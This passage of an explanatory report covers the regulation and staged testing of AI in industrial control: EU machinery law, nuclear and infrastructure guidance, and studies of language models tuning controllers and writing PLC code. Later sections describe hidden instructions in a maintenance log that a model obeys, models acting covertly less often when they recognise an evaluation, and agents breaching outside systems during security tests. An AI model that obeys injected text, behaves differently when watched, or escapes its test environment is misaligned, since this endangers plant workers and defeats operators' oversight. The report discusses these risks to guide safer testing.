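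Four industry associations, including the European machine-tool makers, objected to this uncertainty. According to IBF Solutions, they asked for the AI categories to apply no sooner than 24 months after the guide had settled their meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request in November 2025. It argued that a delay would lead to more uncertainty and more non-compliant machines, and that outside assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, though they still wanted more time for cybersecurity.

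### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many sectors. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a listed product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment. As first adopted, the Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to machinery directly, on top of the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A of the Act's product list to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act. These include risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and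 the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

No draft appears to have been public by early October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the omnibus sets fixed dates for high-risk AI, whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to plan on another extension. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have since updated, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

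The omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI used only for performance, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not count if that use is unrelated to safety. But if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, it counts whatever its purpose. Suppose an AI speeds up a machine to save time, and a fault could make the machine eject a part and injure someone. Calling the AI an efficiency tool would not exempt it. If an independent speed limiter reliably prevents the accident, the maker has a better argument that the AI's failure endangers nobody. The definition also determines which AI systems the replacement requirements will cover.

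### Less duplication, or a gap?

EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, presents the case for the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Previously, a safety camera could have come under two laws with different requirements. Under the omnibus, its maker should not have to assess the camera under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

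The saving may be smaller than this suggests. The AI Act already let makers combine its checks with those in product law, and the omnibus describes the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. The main benefit would be a single set of requirements written for machines, if the Commission produces a good one.

Two ETUC officials make the opposing case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), arguing that worker safeguards are unsettled until August 2028. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

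The Machinery Regulation closes part of this gap. From January 2027, a learned braking system of this kind needs outside assessment, at least if "self-evolving" is read broadly. The Regulation also requires such systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep that data for a year. That would not fully satisfy Ståhl and Romani, because the records are meant to show the authorities that the system conforms, and this rule gives the driver no right to see them.

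The AI Act's rules for high-risk products were originally due in August 2027, but the omnibus postponed them by a year for every product on the list, including lifts and toys. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the rules would not have applied to it until August 2028, so the move did not cause the whole delay.

Even if the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements for lifts take effect on the fixed date without further legislation. The replacement requirements for machinery exist only once the Commission has adopted them. Parliament and the Council of member states then have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the machinery requirements by about the beginning of April 2028.

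In the meantime, makers may follow standards written for the AI Act, and their machines will be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee. They have a point, since most of these requirements do not exist yet and the AI Act's standards are late. Existing rules on machine safety still apply, so only the detailed AI requirements, such as those on training data, are missing.

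### Permission to test on real machines

One provision of the omnibus comes close to a supervised trial stage. Member states may let makers test high-risk AI for machinery in real conditions before it goes on sale. A state that does so must adopt a framework for these tests and notify the Commission. The maker must then agree a test plan with the national authority.

Many of the conditions come from the AI Act's existing rules on real-world tests. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by another six, and qualified people have to oversee it. A test would need the extension to cover a full year of weather, since six months would miss either summer or winter.

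The existing rules also require that people can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The omnibus carries other conditions over to machinery, but not this one. A milling machine could never have met it in full, because nobody can reverse a cut. National authorities could make up for the omission by requiring test plans to use scrap material or leave extra metal on the workpiece.

The provision permits tests without making them a condition of sale. It also doesn't require a shadow or advisory period before the AI acts.

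### Critical infrastructure

The AI Act still applies directly to some plants. Its high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Legal 500, the requirements for critical infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027. AI that only saves energy at a waterworks would usually fall outside the list, and chemical plants are not on it.

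Systems on the market before that date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The same applies to further units of the same type and model. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change, because a company could argue that it changes only the system's learned parameters and not its design.

Guidance for infrastructure gives more practical detail. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published their principles for AI in industrial systems with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies encourage companies to follow the principles but don't require it. They advise testing on separate infrastructure before production, which is the closest any of these texts comes to the staged method. They also recommend limits on active control without a human in the loop.

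The guidance also advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For the feed tank, an engineer might return control to the PID loop if the AI's data are more than ten seconds old, or if the measured level differs by three percentage points from what the flows imply. Writing these numbers down in advance means the night shift doesn't have to decide under pressure whether to switch off the AI.

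CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to check first whether they need AI at all, or whether an established technology would do the job. In their hypothetical example of a model that predicts generator failures, the company sets requirements before it recommends the purchase. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare. These requirements work like a stage gate at the start of a project.

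The advice includes teaching operators to check an AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can hear and feel. The plant, the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and the firm that connects the parts also need to agree who is responsible for what. This matters during an incident, when the supplier may be the only one who knows which version of the model is running.

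The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The warning is strongly worded for a document of this kind, but it is not legally binding and does not rule out using language models in other roles.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators need a regulator's permission for much of what they do, so even an informal paper from regulators can influence their plans. A 2024 paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sorts uses of AI into regions by how independently the AI acts and how much its failure would affect safety or security. The paper's examples for regions 1 and 2 are illustrative.

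| Region | Who decides | Effect of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with the AI's help | Minimal or none | An AI summarises maintenance records for a planner |
| 2 | Mainly the AI | Minimal or none | An AI runs the ventilation of a visitor centre |
| 3 | A person, with the AI's help | Could be significant | An AI helps to design or maintain a safety system |
| 4 | Mainly the AI | Could be significant | An AI optimises control and protection |

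In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output, but an error they miss could seriously affect safety, so the regulators call for a robust checking process. If several reactors use the same AI, one hidden error could affect them all. In region 4, people may not have time to check the AI's output.

When an AI moves from advice to direct control, it moves from region 1 to region 2, or from region 3 to region 4. A good record in the advisory stage does not make a failure less serious. Engineers can reduce the consequences of a failure only by limiting the AI's authority or adding protection that does not depend on the AI.

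A system is easy to put in the wrong region. The three regulators describe an AI that decides which maintenance on a reactor's turbine can be skipped. Less maintenance could make the turbine shut down unexpectedly more often, which would shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its protection system. The AI could therefore affect reactor safety even though its task appears unrelated to it.

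The regulators prefer the simplest technology that does the job, because engineers can analyse more of the ways it might fail. If a plant uses AI, they suggest pairing it with simple conventional equipment that keeps unknown failures from causing harm. No specific standard exists for an AI that advises reactor operators, so the plant would have to collect the standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, identify the gaps, and explain how it deals with each one.

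For some uses, regulators expect the consequences of failure to be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify. They are more open to AI where it removes people from danger. One example is work in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. If the AI is very unlikely to damage the box, the lower radiation dose to workers may outweigh the risk.

Under its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. Approval in one country does not bind the regulators in the other two, and any future AI rules would go through each agency's usual procedure. The general rules in the United States are also changing, because a May 2025 executive order, aimed mainly at faster licensing, directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. An operator who checks an AI project against today's rules may have to repeat part of the work once they change.

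The International Atomic Energy Agency published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in September 2025. It covers AI systems from design and development to deployment and maintenance, along with data, human factors and explainability. One section is on graded approaches, which match the amount of scrutiny to the risk. The document's typical examples of AI in reactor operation and maintenance are monitoring equipment, diagnosing faults and planning repairs, all of which leave decisions to people.

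The IAEA says that moving AI from research to working plants is far from straightforward, partly because of the industry's safety culture and the difficulty of getting enough good data. Its recommendations are expert opinions and do not represent a consensus of the member states. The agency's separate safety standards remain the reference for nuclear safety.

### Japan's guidelines for plant safety

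Japan has guidelines written specifically for AI in plants such as refineries and chemical works. Its industry ministry, labour ministry and fire and disaster agency (FDMA) first issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in 2020. The guidelines are voluntary and cover uses from predicting pipe wall thickness to optimising plant operation.

The method derives the requirements for the model from what the plant needs. For example, a plant might use an AI to estimate how much metal is left in a corroding pipe, so that it can replace the pipe before it leaks. The AI must then very rarely overestimate the thickness, because an overestimate could leave a dangerous pipe in service. An underestimate only leads to early replacement, which the plant can treat as a matter of cost. The developers then check whether the training data contain enough thin pipes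 and enough examples of each material and fluid.

Checks must be stricter when the possible harm is more serious and when people or other systems cannot prevent it. An AI that only advises may therefore need less evidence than one that acts alone. This gives companies a reason to start with advice, though the guidelines do not require this.

### Which texts demand what?

| Text | Legal force | Scope | Main demands | Are all the stages compulsory? |
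|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Binding in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Makers of machines, and people who substantially modify them | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions; limits on tasks and movement; records of safety decisions | No |
| AI requirements to be added to it under the omnibus | Binding once adopted; due to apply by 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in machinery | Protection consistent with the AI Act, including human oversight and monitoring after sale | Not in the omnibus; the detailed text is still to come |
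| Real-world tests under the omnibus | Optional for member states; binding conditions for those who take part | High-risk AI for machinery before sale | Test plan agreed with an authority; time limit; qualified oversight | No, only a plan for the test itself |
| AI Act rules for critical infrastructure | Binding in the EU from 2 December 2027 | Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among others | Risk management, data quality, records and human oversight | No |
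| Principles from CISA and ASD's ACSC and partners | Guidance | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Tests before production; limits on active control; thresholds for returning to non-AI systems; no safety decisions by language models | No, but they recommend a sequence of tests |
| Paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Neither a requirement nor formal guidance | AI in nuclear applications | Scrutiny according to autonomy and the effect of failure; simple technology; several layers of protection | No |
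| IAEA report | Expert opinion | AI in nuclear power plants | Attention to the whole life of the system, its data and its risks | No |
| Japanese guidelines | Voluntary | AI in refineries, chemical works and similar plants | Quality requirements traced from the plant's needs to the training data | No |

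## Do the stages still work for general-purpose AI?

The stages work best when a language model has finished its job before the plant starts, because engineers can then test what it produced like any other controller or program. They work less well when the model keeps proposing changes, and least well when it acts on the equipment itself, because a trial then covers only the answers the model happened to give. Engineers also can't take for granted, as they could with a PID loop, that the AI will behave in service as it did in tests or that it cannot get out of the test environment.

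### What a language model changes

Most of the AI controllers described so far receive measurements and return a few numbers. A language model reads and writes text, and an agent built on one can also use other software.

| Difference | Example on the feed tank | What follows for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended outputs | Asked for a setpoint, the model proposes bypassing the level switch | Nobody can test every output, so the PLC must reject anything outside a fixed list |
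| Variable answers | The same readings lead to a setpoint of 60% one day and 66% the next | Replaying a log once is not enough |
| Slow responses | A reply usually takes five seconds but sometimes two minutes | Tests have to include the longest delay |
| Instructions hidden in data | A note in the maintenance log says to raise the level to 90%, and the model obeys it | A trial with harmless notes reveals little about harmful ones |
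| Supplier updates | The supplier replaces the model overnight under the same name | Evidence on the old version only partly applies |
| Tools beyond the task | The agent can also edit alarm settings | Its authority includes everything its account can change |

Rare errors take many tests to find when a model's answers to the same input vary. Suppose the model gives a dangerous setpoint in 1% of its replies to one set of readings. By the rule of three, engineers would have to test those readings about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error, and then do the same for every other set of readings.

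The average response time is equally misleading because it hides the slowest replies. If the level rises two points a minute, it climbs four points during a two-minute wait for a reply. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the slowest replies as well as the mean, and running hardware-in-the-loop tests.

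### When the model designs a fixed controller

In the first of three uses, the model helps engineers design a conventional controller and has no further role. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with language models small enough to run on a plant's own workstation, which keeps the data on site and prevents unexpected updates. The models chose the gains of proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which are PID controllers without the derivative term. All the tests ran in simulation. A real plant would receive only the finished controller.

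On a single control loop in a chemical reactor, the language model did worse than a decades-old method that makes the loop oscillate and calculates the gains from the oscillation. The tracking error was 0.162 with the model and 0.106 with the old method. The best value found by numerical search was 0.102.

The harder test had four connected tanks and two pumps. Each pump mainly affected the level that the other was supposed to control, and one level had to rise while the other fell. The team scored each controller by its total tracking error plus 0.75 times the total pump movement, so a lower score was better.

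| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pumps held constant | 22.7 |
| Conventional tuning, one loop at a time | 28.6 |
| Language model without a description of the plant | 29.7 |
| Language model told how the pumps affect the levels | 16.9 |
| The same, refined by numerical search | 12.0 |
| Virtual reference feedback tuning, refined by the same search | 11.1 |

The winner, virtual reference feedback tuning, needs one recorded experiment and no language model. Suppose engineers want the level to cover a tenth of the remaining distance to its setpoint at each step, and in the recording it rose from 10 to 11 cm. Under that rule, the setpoint would have been 20 cm, leaving an error of 9 cm. If the pump was then running 4.5 volts above its base value, a gain of 0.5 volts per centimetre would have given the same command. The method fits the gains to all the recorded steps at once.

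Engineers still have to choose how fast the loop should respond. The language model picked a usable value in eight of ten attempts, while the median of the measured response times worked in all ten.

The best argument for the language model is that it needed few trials. It reached its score of 16.9 after 18 simulated runs, whereas a global numerical search needed about 360 to become reliable. On a three-loop plant, the model and numerical search together needed about 294 runs, while the global search alone needed roughly 2,400. Shu and colleagues did not try virtual reference feedback tuning on that plant.

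They also found that the wording of the request influenced the model's proposals. The request included a sample answer with a gain of 200 for one loop and 8 for the other, and the model proposed similarly lopsided gains. With a neutral sample, the average cost fell to 13.9, but results varied much more from run to run. Engineers who use a model this way should record the full request along with the gains, because a small edit can lead to a different controller.

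None of this variability affects the plant once the gains are fixed. The PI controller responds without delay, is unaffected by notes in the maintenance log and stays the same when the supplier updates the model. Engineers can commission it like any other PI controller.

### When the model writes control code

A PLC program is also fixed once loaded, but it is harder to check than a few gains. As with AI-written G-code, it can look correct and still do the wrong thing. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 small programming tasks and compared each generated program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan (one pass through the PLC's cycle). Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly.

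How often the testers checked the outputs made a large difference. Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98, and checking at every fifth scan would have missed 34. In one program, three of four outputs were wrong for two scans until a reset hid the error, and even a brief error can do harm if the output releases a clamp.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to simulated machinery. One program signalled a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper closed slowly, the lift rose without the workpiece. GPT-5.5, the best of six models on hard tasks, succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 24.5% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. When its programs for hard motion-control cases ran, they broke a safety rule in 65% of runs. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, the newer model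 that did well at writing G-code.

Automatic checking did not reliably help. *SemaPLC* (2026) releases a program only after it passes several checks. The version that Kim and colleagues adapted for their test raised GPT-5.5's success rate on medium-difficulty material-handling cases from 85% to 95%, but success on hard cases fell from 29% to 10%.

Another system wrote a program that would not release a workpiece until the receiving device confirmed it had the piece, but the device could confirm this only after the release. The system had also written the properties used to check the program and made the same mistake in them, so the program passed. A plant simulator built by someone else exposed the deadlock. That simulator had not been compared with real equipment, so a program that passes in simulation still needs a hardware-in-the-loop test and a supervised start on the machine.

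### When every proposal must pass a check

In the second use, the model stays involved after the plant starts, but other software checks each proposal. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this to machines that pull a continuous film over motor-driven rollers. Too much or too little tension wrinkles or damages the film. Language-model agents built a model of the line, chose a conventional controller and adjusted its gains when the line behaved differently from the model.

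Each adjustment had to meet three conditions in simulation. Motor torque and its rate of change had to stay within limits, performance had to improve, and the worst error had to stay within a tolerance when the simulated line's properties varied. The abstract mentions a lab-scale system, but the "real" line in the tests was a second simulation. Li and colleagues leave hardware trials to future work.

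| Test | Tension error at first | After adjustments | Model-predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of tension setpoint | 2.36 N | 1.04 N after two | 1.62 N |
| Tenfold increase in film speed | 1.67 N | 0.29 N after three | 1.01 N |

The adjusted controller beat the baseline in both tests. But the study doesn't describe similar rounds of adjustment for model-predictive control, so some of the advantage may come from the extra tuning rather than the language model.

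There is more reason to doubt the check itself, which relied on the design simulation to show which adjustments were safe. In that simulation, the first controller had a tension error of 0.38 N, about a sixth of its error on the "real" line. The team had made the simulation and the line differ on purpose, for example by setting friction a third too low in the simulation. As with domain randomisation, varying the simulation's properties helps only if the range includes those of the real line.

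*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several ways of checking language models' proposals in a simulated chemical plant with 11 independent safety functions. When a fault occurred, a model could start a spare pump, change a setpoint or reduce production, but could not alter the safety limits. If nobody intervened, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant. With checked proposals from three of the four models tested, between five and eight did.

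One check was a fixed set of rules. The model had to cite evidence from the plant's own records, name the hazard and show that the procedure allowed the action. Its own diagnosis did not count as evidence. A stricter version also simulated the next 30 minutes and calculated a safety margin, which for an upper limit is

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

The feed tank has a normal level of 60% and a limit of 95%, so its margin is 0.8 at a level of 67% and 0.4 at 81%. The check rejects a plan that reduces the lowest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. If the level would peak at 67% without the plan and at 81% with it, the check rejects the plan because the lowest margin drops by 0.4.

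In another check, the language model judged its own proposals in a second call. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without any check, 15 when the model judged itself and 7 with the fixed rules. A model that misreads a fault can repeat the mistake when it judges its proposal, so self-review adds little protection.

The simulated forecasts in this study came from a perfect copy of the plant, which no real site has. In the *BALLAST* tests, violations appeared when the digital twin's pump and valve no longer matched the plant's.

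Some researchers treat checked proposals as the standard design. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, present the model as a planner and require an outside program to approve its every proposal. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), control passes to the safety system if no safe plan emerges in time. The drawback is that every slow reply becomes a demand on the safety system. It would be better to hand over to an ordinary fallback controller first and leave the safety system for cases where that fails too.

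The staged method still suits this second use if engineers test the checker as thoroughly as the model. They can give the checker proposals they know are dangerous, including some that no model has made yet, and count how many it lets through.

### When the model acts on equipment

Only two of the 2025 and 2026 studies considered here report language models controlling physical equipment, and both used small rigs. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a model running on OpenAI's servers set the power of two laboratory heaters while a fan disturbed one of them. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes tests of three setups in a physical greenhouse: a model working from its instructions alone, one with access to a database, and one with a program that predicts the effects of its actions.

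Heaters and greenhouses change slowly, and mistakes in controlling them usually have minor consequences. Even so, the heater team paused its emulated plant for 30 seconds at a time while the model worked out its next command, which isn't possible with a real reactor.

If a plant tries direct control, the steps for widening authority still apply, but narrow limits on the model matter more than its record of good performance. The PLC should accept nothing from the model except a setpoint within a fixed range, and the model's account should have no access to alarms, controller gains or other equipment. These restrictions make an open-ended system nearly as limited as the AI described in the tank's safety case, which could choose its setpoints at random without causing an alarm.

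### Does good behaviour in a test carry over?

A PID loop behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but the text given to a language model may reveal to it that it is in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

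Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being evaluated. Neither study was an industrial-control trial. A model that adjusts a tank level may have no reason to behave differently in a test, but engineers can't assume this from a good test result.

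A model could recognise a simulated plant by its unusually clean signals or by the occurrence of ten rare faults in one afternoon. Shadow mode uses real measurements, but engineers often have to tell the AI which action the plant actually received, and a language model could infer from this that it is not in control. Making test data look like live data reduces these clues but doesn't remove them all.

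Passing a test is weaker evidence for a general-purpose AI than for a conventional controller, especially about rare, harmful actions, though a failure is still a good reason to stop. Trials with real but limited authority help because they test the AI under the conditions in which it will be used, at least until the limits widen.

### Is the test environment closed?

The simulation stage is supposed to be physically harmless because the AI acts only on a model of the plant. For an agent that can run programs and use a network, this is true only if the agent cannot reach systems outside the simulation.

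Such isolation failed at two AI companies in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

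These tests measured hacking ability, so they don't establish how likely an agent that tunes boilers is to leave its simulator. But they do show that even specialist AI companies can be wrong about whether a test is contained. A plant's test computer may share a network, a password or a remote-maintenance link with the control system. Before the first trial, engineers should try to reach the control system from the test computer, give that computer passwords that work nowhere else, and copy plant data to it through hardware that physically allows traffic only in that direction.

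### Narrow outputs or general knowledge?

If an AI's outputs are narrow and fixed, engineers can work out the worst it could do, as in the tank's safety case. They may lose little in routine operation by restricting it this way. The language-model agent that supervised a simulated distillation column did worse than fixed setpoints. In *Numbers Beat Words*, the language model beat some simpler methods on the four tanks, but the best simpler method beat it both there and on the single loop.

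Supporters of general models reply that industrial plants need help most in situations nobody prepared for. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) offers some evidence from a simulated wheat field. It compares language-model agents with a reinforcement-learning controller that decides when to water and fertilise.

| Conditions | Yield with reinforcement learning | Yield with language-model agents |
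|---|---|---|
| Those used to train the reinforcement-learning controller | 5,976 kg per hectare | 4,152 kg per hectare |
| Different weather, place and soil | 110 kg per hectare | 6,519 kg per hectare |

The language-model agents had no training for the task, yet they used less than 28% as much of each fertiliser and of water as the reinforcement-learning controller. But that controller had trained under a single set of conditions, so it was easy to beat once conditions changed. A controller trained across many years, places and soils would have been a fairer comparison. A field also allows a day for each decision, far longer than most industrial plants do.

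The faults in *OperAItor* are closer to the problem industry faces. Checked language models kept the simulated plant running through many faults that would otherwise have stopped it. The comparison was with no intervention, so it does not show whether a trained operator would have done as well.

*OperAItor* also combines the two approaches. The model can draw on alarms, trends and plant documents to interpret an unfamiliar fault, but it can respond only with commands from a short list. This seems the most promising role for general-purpose AI in a running plant, provided the process is slow enough for the model to answer in time and PID loops handle routine control. But in four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single commands that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could have saved the run. A longer list might have helped, but engineers would have to work out the worst effect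 of every command they added.
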